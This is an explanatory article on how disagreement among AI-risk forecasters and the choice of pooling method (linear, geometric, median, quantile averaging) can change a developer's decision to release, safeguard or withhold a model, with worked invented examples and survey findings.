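# How disagreement among individual forecasters changes decisions about AI risk

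## Forecasts, pooling and the decision they feed

A forecast of AI risk is a probability someone assigns to a harmful event, such as criminals using a new model to write malware they could not have written alone. There are few past cases to count, so companies, governments and research groups ask experts. The experts often disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, and someone has to act on their conflicting estimates.

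Suppose a developer has trained a new AI model and asks five experts how likely the model is to have a dangerous capability, one that people could use to do serious harm. Four of them put the probability at 3% or lower, and the fifth puts it at 60%. The developer can release the model as it is, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. It could combine the five answers into a single probability and choose on that basis, or it could work out which option would be best under each answer and compare the results. The two methods can lead to different choices. Published studies that apply the second method to a real AI decision appear to be scarce, so calculations on made-up cases often have to substitute for evidence.

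The spread is realistic enough. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for existential risk from AI, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

### Losses and switching probabilities

A forecaster's distribution is the set of probabilities they give to the possible outcomes, or to the possible dates of an event. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model has the dangerous capability, a single number p is enough, since the other outcome gets 1 − p. Describing a distribution over a quantity takes more numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. It collected three points on each expert's distribution: the values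 they gave a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. The median expert's middle value was 18%, and the lower value was 9%.

The developer cannot choose an option from a probability alone. It also needs a loss table, which shows how bad each option would be in each possible state of the world. Here is one for the five-expert case, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Loss if the capability is absent | Loss if it is present | Expected loss at probability p |
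|---|---|---|---|
| Release as is | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Release with safeguards | 4 | 24 | 4 + 20p |
| Hold back | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Safeguards carry a loss of 4 even on a harmless model, because someone has to build them and they get in users' way. On a dangerous model, they prevent most of the damage. Holding the model back carries a loss of 12 whether or not it is dangerous, because the developer gives up its benefits.

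The last column is the expected loss: the average cost of an option, with each state weighted by its probability. For safeguards that is 4(1 − p) + 24p, or 4 + 20p. The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. (A developer with a special horror of catastrophe can still use this rule, by entering a larger number than 100 in the top row.)

A switching probability is the probability at which the best option changes. When p is tiny, releasing the model as is costs almost nothing in expectation and wins. Its expected loss climbs fast, though, and it meets that of safeguards where

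100p = 4 + 20p, which gives p = 4/80 = 5%.

Safeguards in turn meet holding back where

4 + 20p = 12, which gives p = 8/20 = 40%.

Below 5%, the developer does best to release the model as is. Between 5% and 40% it should add safeguards, and above 40% it should hold the model back. Releasing as is and holding back have the same expected loss at 12%, but this doesn't affect the decision because adding safeguards has a lower expected loss there, 6.4.

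Both results follow from one formula. Let C be the extra loss from the more cautious option if the capability is absent, and B the amount by which that option reduces the loss if the capability is present. The switching probability is C / (C + B). Moving from plain release to safeguards has C = 4 and B = 76, and moving from safeguards to holding back has C = 8 and B = 12. The switching probability depends only on the ratio of B to C, so the units don't matter, but any doubt about the losses makes it uncertain too. If the loss from an unprotected release of a dangerous model were 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else the same, the first switching probability would fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

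Medicine has a well-known version of this construction. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two such probabilities for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise orders a test and bases the decision on the result. This closely resembles the developer's case, except that a test provides information, while safeguards only limit damage.

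Switching probabilities also determine which disagreements affect a decision, because two forecasters choose differently only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of one. Under the table above, experts at 0.1% and 3% would make the same choice even though their estimates differ by a factor of thirty, but experts at 4% and 6% would choose differently.

### Making one distribution out of several

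Pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several forecasters' distributions into one pooled distribution. It is so common that it has become part of the definition of expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, describes elicitation as formal methods for "extracting and aggregating expert judgments".

The simplest method is the linear pool, the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities:

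p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. They represent how much whoever pools the forecasts trusts each forecaster. With equal weights, the pool is the plain mean, which *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the most frequently used method across many fields, including meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that all previous analyses of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (2016, 2022 and 2023), the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, also averaged the respondents' probabilities year by year.

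The geometric pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. For each outcome one raises every forecaster's probability to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales so that the pooled probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds o are p / (1 − p). With equal weights:

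o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows how linear and geometric pooling differ in a case with three outcomes. One expert gives the outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%, while the geometric pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. The second expert's 5% lowers the second outcome much more under the geometric pool, and rescaling then raises the first outcome to 75%, the figure given by the more confident expert. Under the linear pool, an outcome's figure depends only on what the forecasters gave that outcome.

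The gap between linear and geometric pooling widens as probabilities get small, which is where many AI risk forecasts sit. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric pool about 3.2%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% barely moves the linear pool, to 5.05%, but drops the geometric pool to about 1.0%. Whether that sensitivity is desirable depends on whether the forecaster who said 0.1% has strong evidence or is overconfident. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that geometric pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real-world data, but a developer can't infer from average accuracy over many questions whether the outlier is right about this one.

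The geometric pool also has a practical weakness. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, however many forecasters disagree, and the formula is undefined if another forecaster answers 100%. Adamczewski ran into this problem with the survey data because, for nearly every year, many respondents' fitted distributions gave values indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Extreme answers can be capped first, but the result then depends heavily on whether the cap is, say, 1% or 0.1%. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that published its members' combined forecasts on AI timelines and AI takeover, dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

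The median is the third common method:

p = the middle value when p₁, p₂, …, pₙ stand in order of size, or the mean of the two middle values when n is even.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, bases its community prediction on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. Murphy and colleagues use medians for most of their headline results. Adamczewski also uses the median for AI timelines, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement. The choice is mainly for convenience, because the answer is the same whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

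Extreme answers barely affect a median. If the highest of five forecasts rises from 10% to 99%, the median stays the same. The 1,321 researchers' answers have a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so the choice between them changes the pooled forecast by more than a factor of three.

Medians also may not add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. If three forecasters each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the three medians add up to 30%. Murphy and colleagues switch from medians to averages for two questions where panellists divided 100% among scenarios for AI's progress or its impact.

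### When the choice comes in

Pooling is a step in a process, and what matters for the developer is whether the choice comes after that step or before it.

The usual order is to pool first and then decide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, sets out a detailed procedure of this sort. Its intended uses include go/no-go decisions on AI models. The modellers break a risk such as cybercrime into parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. For each part, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their first answers and revise them. The modellers fit a distribution to each revised answer and run a simulation. Each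 run draws one expert at random, with equal probability, takes every quantity from that expert's distributions, and computes the harm. The result over many runs is an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' views about total harm, which supports claims of the form "an X% chance of more than Y dollars of damage a year".

Each draw in that simulation uses one expert's beliefs throughout, so getting a separate answer for each expert would only require labelling the draws and sorting them by expert before mixing. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the most influential disagreements among their experts to decide which quantities deserve more study. This is different from checking whether each expert's numbers would lead to the same go or no-go decision.

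The second procedure reverses the order. For each forecaster, the developer computes the expected loss of every option under that forecaster's distribution and records the option with the lowest. The loss table stays the same for all forecasters. Experts may well disagree about losses too, but if the losses and probabilities both varied, nobody could tell which had changed the choice. The result is a list of options, one per forecaster. If they all match, the disagreement made no difference to this decision. Otherwise, the developer needs a further rule to choose among them.

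A report can also present the individual forecasts without combining them. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) lists as a key issue when it does and does not make sense to combine experts' judgements. Adamczewski proposes a partial version, which keeps a pooled curve for AI timelines but puts the range of opinion next to it. The proposed wording is that the median expert thinks it 20% likely that the automation of all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, while the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for that date. A reader whose own switching probability lies between 1% and 60% then knows that at least a quarter of the experts fall on each side of it. The reader still has to make the decision, however, and quartiles do not show which experts gave which answers or why.

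### The five forecasters, one at a time

The developer's five experts, A to E, put the probability that the dangerous capability is present at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 60% respectively. Combining each forecast with the loss table gives the following expected loss for each option.

| Forecaster | Probability | Release as is | Release with safeguards | Hold back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
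| A | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.02 | 12 | Release as is |
| B | 1% | 1 | 4.2 | 12 | Release as is |
| C | 2% | 2 | 4.4 | 12 | Release as is |
| D | 3% | 3 | 4.6 | 12 | Release as is |
| E | 60% | 60 | 16 | 12 | Hold back |

Four forecasts favour releasing the model as is and one favours holding it back. None favours safeguards, which are the best option only for a probability between 5% and 40%, a range that falls entirely between D's forecast and E's. The forecasts and losses are all invented.

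## Why pooling first can change the choice

If the developer pools its five forecasts before choosing, the choice depends on the pool. The forecasts were 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 60%. Their mean is 13.2%, their median is 2%, and the geometric pool is about 2.4%. The loss table then gives these expected losses:

| Pool | Pooled probability | Release as is | Release with safeguards | Hold back | Best option |
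|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 13.2% | 13.2 | 6.6 | 12 | Release with safeguards |
| Median | 2% | 2 | 4.4 | 12 | Release as is |
| Geometric, equal weights | 2.4% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 12 | Release as is |

The developer does what the forecasts of A, B, C and D imply if it uses the median or the geometric pool. If it uses the mean, it adds safeguards, even though they were not the best option under any of the five forecasts.

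The three pools differ mainly in how much E's forecast affects them. The mean passes the 5% switching probability when E's forecast exceeds 18.9%. The geometric pool reaches 5% only when E's forecast reaches 98.4%, and the median stays below 5% whatever E forecasts.

### An option that nobody put first

Safeguards are a close second under all five forecasts. They cost 3.9 more than a plain release under A's forecast and 4 more than holding back under E's. Each of the other two options does much worse under at least one forecast. E expects a plain release to cost 48 more than holding back, while A to D expect holding back to cost between 9 and 11.9 more than a plain release. Averaged over the five forecasters, safeguards cost 3.0 more than each forecaster's best option, holding back costs 8.4 more, and a plain release costs 9.6 more.

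This can be a sensible hedge. Someone who hears one forecast of sunshine and another of a violent storm may take a raincoat, although they would take nothing if they had heard only the first and stay home if they had heard only the second. The developer is in the same position if it has to choose now, can't tell which of the five forecasters is right about the model, and thinks each is equally likely to be. In that case, its own probability is 13.2%.

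The weights don't have to be exactly equal for safeguards to be the best option. If A to D share equally whatever weight E doesn't get, safeguards are best for any weight on E between about 6% and 66%. A developer who thinks E is probably wrong can therefore still have good reason to choose safeguards, since they are the best option even with only a 10% chance that E is right.

The 13.2% average is an artefact if the experts were answering different questions. Perhaps A to D judged the model as the developer will ship it, and E judged what it could do after being retrained to remove its protections. Both sides could then be right, but their average would not be an answer to either question. The developer would do better to work out which situation its decision concerns. The average is also an artefact if nobody would defend the weights behind it, and E's forecast gets a fifth of the weight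 only because five people came to the meeting.

### When the forecasters agree

When all forecasters use the same loss table and all prefer one option to another, that option also has the lower expected loss under the linear pool. This holds even when the pool's choice looks odd, as it does here.

The proof takes two lines. Write L(a, s) for the loss from option a in state s, and pᵢ(s) for the probability that forecaster i gives to that state. Forecaster i's expected loss from option a is

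Eᵢ(a) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) L(a, s).

The linear pool gives state s the probability Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s). Putting this into the same formula and changing the order of the sums gives

E(a) = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s)] L(a, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s) L(a, s)] = Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ(a).

The pool's expected loss is the weighted average of the forecasters' expected losses. If every forecaster expects a lower loss from option a than from option b, the pool must too. In the running example, the five expected losses from safeguards are 4.02, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 16. Their average is 6.64, which equals the expected loss at the pooled probability, 4 + 20 × 13.2%.

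This guarantee applies only to pairs of options that everyone ranks the same way. The five experts agree on no pair, because E always dissents, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a pool that favours an option no one put first.

For a yes-or-no event, the median and the geometric pool also preserve unanimous preferences, because the expected loss of each option is linear in the probability p. If a beats b at both the lowest and the highest forecast, it also beats b at every probability between them, and all three pools lie within that range.

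With three outcomes, the geometric pool can overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose a model produces an alarming test result, which could come from a bug in the test, test answers that leaked into the training data, or a real dangerous capability. Two experts both give the dangerous capability 19%, but they disagree sharply about the harmless explanations. One gives the bug 80% and the leak 1%, and the other gives the bug 1% and the leak 80%.

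The geometric pool takes the square root of each product:

- bug: √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089
- leak: √(0.01 × 0.80) = 0.089
- capability: √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19

These add up to 0.369. Dividing each by that total gives 24%, 24% and 52%. Each expert's 1% lowers the probability of the explanation the other favours, and rescaling then raises the probability of the only explanation neither dismissed.

Now suppose that continuing with the project leads to a loss of 10 if the capability is real and no loss otherwise, while stopping leads to a loss of 3 either way. Both experts expect a loss of 1.9 from continuing, so both would continue. The linear pool also puts the probability of the capability at 19%, so a developer who relied on it would continue too. Under the geometric pool, the expected loss from continuing is 5.2, and the developer would stop.

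The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the outcomes. If the developer had asked only "capability or no capability?", both experts would have said 19%, and the geometric pool would also have been 19%. Splitting "no capability" into a bug and a leak raises the pooled probability of the capability from 19% to 52%, although neither expert has changed their own estimate of it.

The geometric pool's 52% can even be too low. Suppose the experts initially thought the three explanations equally likely, and then each saw separate evidence. One found strong reason to rule out a leak, and the other found strong reason to rule out a bug. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the experts' probabilities without taking roots, and would get 69% for a real capability.

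A card game is a starker example. Three players each draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Yet all the pools give 50%. Two people can agree on a number for different reasons, and those reasons together may support a very different number. Averaging their forecasts can't recover that number, so preserving unanimity is clearly a virtue only when the forecasters have much the same evidence.

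### Averaging dates

There are two natural ways to average forecasts of when something will happen. Suppose one forecaster expects a certain AI capability in about 2030, with an 80% chance of it arriving between 2028 and 2032. Another expects it in about 2060, with an 80% chance of it arriving between 2058 and 2062. Both distributions are bell-shaped.

Averaging the probabilities year by year, which is the linear pool, gives a distribution with two peaks, around 2030 and 2060, and almost no probability between them. The pooled chance of arrival by 2040 is 50%.

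Another way to pool the forecasts is to average their quantiles, the dates at which each forecaster reaches a given probability. The forecasters reach 10% in 2028 and 2058, so the average reaches 10% in 2043. It reaches 50% in 2045 and 90% in 2047. The pooled forecast is a single narrow hump around 2045, a date that both forecasters consider practically impossible, and the chance of arrival by 2040 is less than 0.1%.

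Someone deciding whether to rush a safety measure that would otherwise be ready in 2040 gets opposite advice from the two averages. Quantile averaging can also overturn a unanimous preference. Both forecasters would refuse to spend anything on a measure that is useful only if the capability arrives in the 2040s, but the averaged quantiles make arrival in that decade almost certain. (For two bell curves of equal width, the geometric pool of the densities is exactly the same curve, so it has the same problem.)

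Quantile averaging nevertheless has theoretical and empirical support. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the smaller variance. In the example, both means fall in 2045, but the standard deviation is about 15 years for averaged probabilities and about 1.6 years for averaged quantiles. The quantile average also did better in the paper's comparison of the two methods on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation.

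Those economists were forecasting familiar quantities from similar data, and their distributions tend to overlap. If forecasters have roughly the same view of the world and each misses by a little in one direction or the other, averaging their dates cancels some of the errors, while averaging their probabilities adds width that is mostly noise. But two people who expect AI to develop in entirely different ways don't share a view of the world, and the gap between the humps is information that a decision-maker should want to keep.

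### Averaging the inputs

Forecasters often supply the parts of a calculation instead of its result. The developer might ask each expert for the chance that a model has a dangerous capability and the chance that someone causes harm if it does. It can then average the experts' answers to each question and multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's two answers and average the results.

| Panel | First expert's inputs | Second expert's inputs | Their conclusions | Mean conclusion | From averaged inputs |
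|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9% and 9% | 9% | 25% |
| Aligned | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 81% and 1% | 41% | 25% |

In the opposed panel, one expert thinks the capability is likely but hard to misuse, and the other thinks it is unlikely but easy to misuse. Both estimate the risk of harm at 9%. Averaging their inputs before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, almost three times either expert's estimate. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 15%, both experts would skip it, but a developer using the averaged inputs would take it. The unanimity proof does not apply here because the developer averaged the inputs rather than the experts' final risk estimates.

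In the aligned panel, one expert is worried about both steps and the other about neither. Averaging their inputs again gives 25%, while averaging their conclusions gives 41%. A developer whose switching probability is 30% would make the wrong choice if it relied on the averaged inputs, at least if it thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right.

Averaged inputs can't distinguish the two panels because the answers to each question, taken separately, are identical: one 0.9 and one 0.1. What differs is who gave which. The general rule is

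mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance is positive when experts who give a high answer to one question also tend to give a high answer to the other. It is −16 percentage points in the opposed panel and +16 in the aligned one. The error from averaging first can be much larger over a longer chain. If one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99% for each, their conclusions are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 2.6%.

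Pooling first can also change the choice when experts disagree about losses. One expert may give an accident a 2% probability and expect damage of 400 if it happens, while another gives it a 40% probability and expects damage of 20. Each has an expected loss of 8, so neither would pay 10 to prevent the accident. But the averages are a 21% probability and damage of 210, which imply an expected loss of about 44 and would justify paying. The unanimity proof needed a common loss table to rule out such cases.

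The same problem can arise with only one input when it is used repeatedly over time. Suppose two forecasters put the annual chance of a major AI accident at 10% and 0.1%. For the coming year, the linear pool of 5.05% correctly represents the view of someone who thinks either could be right. If that person uses 5.05% for every year, they get a 7% chance of fifty years without an accident. Calculating the fifty-year chance for each forecaster and then averaging gives 48%. The results differ because each year without an accident is evidence for the forecaster who said 0.1%, and a fixed pooled rate doesn't reflect that evidence.

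### The "Dissolving AI Risk" calculation

A well-known attempt to combine AI forecasts had several of these problems. In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. Its central estimate for the probability of catastrophe once advanced AI exists was 15%, and it said 3% would be low enough to change its direction. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that the best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

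The essay used six steps from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, all of which have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the typical answers together gave 18.7%.

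Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. Each of 5,000 runs picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, so a run could combine answers from different people, and multiplied the six answers. About half the runs gave a result below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more. The simple mean was about 9.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%.

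The low results occur because each run multiplies its answers together, so a single low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and an answer of 100% on the last step leaves the product unchanged. A run gives a high result only if its answers are high throughout.

Mixing different respondents' answers lowered both averages. If a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others, mixing the answers destroys that pattern, as averaging the inputs did for the aligned panel. Bates checked this in reply to readers. When each respondent's six answers stayed together, the simple mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large and comes from real survey data. The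 geometric mean was also sensitive to outliers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

The more basic objection was that the 1.6% figure was too low. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. Someone who believes this cannot consistently bet as though the overall chance were 1.6%.

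A bet on two coins shows how the pooling method can change a choice. The first coin is fair, and the second comes up heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. You win $80 if both show heads and otherwise lose $20. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average, and anyone who played many times with a new second coin each time would win about a quarter of the time. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so you would turn down a good bet if you relied on it. Someone who is unsure which probability is correct, but can say how likely each candidate is to be correct, should use the arithmetic mean weighted by those likelihoods.

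Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of results behind it. Bates recommended preparing separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and spending more on finding out which one we live in. The objection undermines the 1.6% figure, at least as a betting probability, but it doesn't undermine this advice.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

The coin argument settles how to average one's own uncertainty, but not how to combine other people's opinions. Those opinions are evidence about the answer, and the correct answer need not be among them. Many forecasters prefer to combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

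*Aggregating forecasts* favours the geometric mean, partly on empirical grounds. It relies on *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, in which Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods on forecasts by some 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the mean and the median. Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138.

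The differences between methods are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each method's score by at least 0.013, more than any change of method did. The geometric mean's advantage may also come from forecasters being too timid. When most forecasts are on the same side of 50%, the geometric mean is usually further from 50% than the mean is, and if forecasters are too timid, any method that moves their forecasts away from 50% will look good. Metaculus forecasters were too timid before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so the advantage may not last. Few of the questions in either dataset resemble a one-off judgement about a new AI model, where one expert says 0.1% and another 60%.

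The theoretical argument for pooling with the geometric mean of odds is that it has a property called external Bayesianity. If new evidence arrives and all the experts agree on how strongly it supports the event, the result should be the same whether they update first and then pool, or pool first and then update. The geometric mean meets this condition because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and so multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too.

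With an equal-weight mean of probabilities, the order of pooling and updating changes the result. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues for this mean, opens with two experts who say 1% and 10%. Suppose new evidence then multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Updating first moves the experts to 9.2% and 52.6%, with a mean of 30.9%. Pooling first gives 5.5%, which the evidence raises to 36.8%.

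Defenders of the mean reply that the weights should not have stayed equal, because the expert who said 10% was less surprised by the evidence and should gain credibility. Suppose the evidence was certain to appear if the event was going to happen and had a 10% chance of appearing otherwise. The expert who said 10% then gave the evidence a probability of 19%, and the other expert gave it 10.9%. Weighting the experts in that proportion gives them 64% and 36% of the weight, and the mean of their updated forecasts is 36.8%, the same as if the developer had pooled first. So the linear pool is consistent if the developer reweights the experts by how well they predicted the evidence, while the geometric pool is consistent because it ignores how well they did. I think the defenders of the mean have the better argument in principle, though it is hard to judge experts' predictions when there are few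 outcomes to check them against.

The two camps disagree most about very small probabilities. Supporters of the geometric mean think its sensitivity to them properly respects an expert who may know something. Critics give the example of two surveyors, one who thinks a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and one who puts the chance at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, yet no sensible person would sleep in that house. Supporters reply that a well-calibrated surveyor would almost never give such a low figure. That is true, but experts sometimes report a model's output without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong, and the geometric mean is a dangerous default for pooling their forecasts.

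The linear and geometric pools are also each optimal under a different scoring rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* compares pooling with picking one expert at random, and identifies the pool that guarantees the largest improvement whatever happens. For the Brier score, this is the linear pool. With forecasts of 10% and 50%, reporting the linear pool's 30% lowers the expected penalty by 0.04 whether or not the event occurs. For the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes far more severely, it is the geometric pool, which gives 25% here. The developer's penalties for mistakes come from its own loss table, not from either score.

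A workable compromise is to use the mean when the forecasts come from rival models of the world, only one of which can be right. When each forecaster has already weighed all the considerations, including the other forecasters' arguments, the geometric mean is a reasonable default. The developer's choice therefore depends on how E reached 60%. If E used a different theory of how the capability emerges, the developer should use the mean of 13.2% and add safeguards. If E considered the same theories as everyone else but weighed them differently, the geometric mean of 2.4% is more defensible, and the developer would release the model as is. Somebody has to ask E which is true, because the five forecasts don't show it.

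## How far AI forecasters disagree, and about what

Real panels rarely divide as neatly as the invented one, where four experts nearly agree and the fifth gives a very different answer. Real forecasters' answers fill most of the range, and each forecaster is also unsure of their own answer. Disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each one matter differently to a decision-maker, because asking different people can widen or shrink the disagreement but won't remove an uncertainty that everyone shares.

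### Splitting the spread in two

Suppose two forecasters predict what share of work hours AI will assist in 2030. The first has a distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The second has a mean of 40% and the same standard deviation. Their equal-weight linear pool has a mean of 30%, and its variance (the average squared distance from that mean) comes from two places:

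- Within-forecaster uncertainty: each forecaster's own variance is 10², or 100, so the average is 100.
- Between-forecaster disagreement: each forecaster's mean lies 10 points from the pooled mean, which adds another 10², or 100.

The total is 200, half from each source. If the second forecaster had expected 60% instead of 40%, the pooled mean would be 40% and the disagreement term would be 20², or 400. Disagreement would then account for 80% of a total of 500.

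The general rule is the law of total variance. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the pooled mean is μ, then

variance of the linear pool = Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first sum measures each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement between forecasters. The rule also applies to yes-or-no events, where a forecast of probability p has variance p(1 − p). For experts A to E, the two sums are 0.060 and 0.055, so disagreement makes up 48% of the total variance.

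### The expert panel

Murphy and colleagues' Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025, and its members received new questions about once a month. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Across all the questions that let them give a range, disagreement between forecasters explained 51% of the variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty explained 49%. Roughly, a typical expert's central estimate differed from the group's average by about as much as the expert thought it might differ from the truth.

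The raw answers to some questions show the disagreement more clearly. Experts forecast what share of US sales revenue from newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. A quarter of them gave central estimates of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less. They also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems when the panel answered. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%.

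Most of this disagreement is between people in the same profession. Differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant, so replacing the panel's economists with computer scientists would not have changed its typical answers much. The researchers also found no large effect from ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. People with these ties made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited, and giving them less weight made no meaningful difference to the aggregate results.

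The 49% and 51% depend on how Murphy and colleagues filled in the parts of each distribution that they didn't ask about. Experts gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three points, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They then took a weighted average of the curves (a linear pool), with weights that made the respondents resemble the people invited.

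Half of each expert's probability lies outside the outer two points, where the fitted curve alone determines how it is spread. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in these tails, to which variance is especially sensitive. The curves also can't have two separate humps in the middle of the range. One panellist described being torn between a story in which AI is overhyped and one in which people are blind to how much it will change. The distribution for a forecaster like that may have two humps, which the fitting would merge into a single broad one.

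On the work-hours question, a rough comparison without fitted curves suggests that disagreement among experts was about as large as the typical expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' central estimates for 2030 ran from 9% to 30%. The median expert's own range, from the lowest of the three points to the highest, ran from 9% to 28%.

A fourth round, in November and December 2025, gave an early test of the central estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected at least 60% by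 2030. Anyone who saw only the median would not have known that such forecasts existed. (The test was small. One reader noted that it had 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, and that the leading models had previously solved three between them.)

### The pace of AI or its effects

Two economists who disagree about growth in 2050 may expect different AI systems, or they may expect the same systems to have different effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

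Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic outcomes both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario in turn.

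On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast of annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.0% under the slow scenario, 2.6% under the moderate one and 3.3% under the rapid one.

Conditional forecasts let the researchers apply the law of total variance twice. They first separated the variation within each scenario from the variation between the scenarios' expected outcomes, then split each part into uncertainty and disagreement. For the economists, the shares of total variance were as follows.

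| Outcome | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
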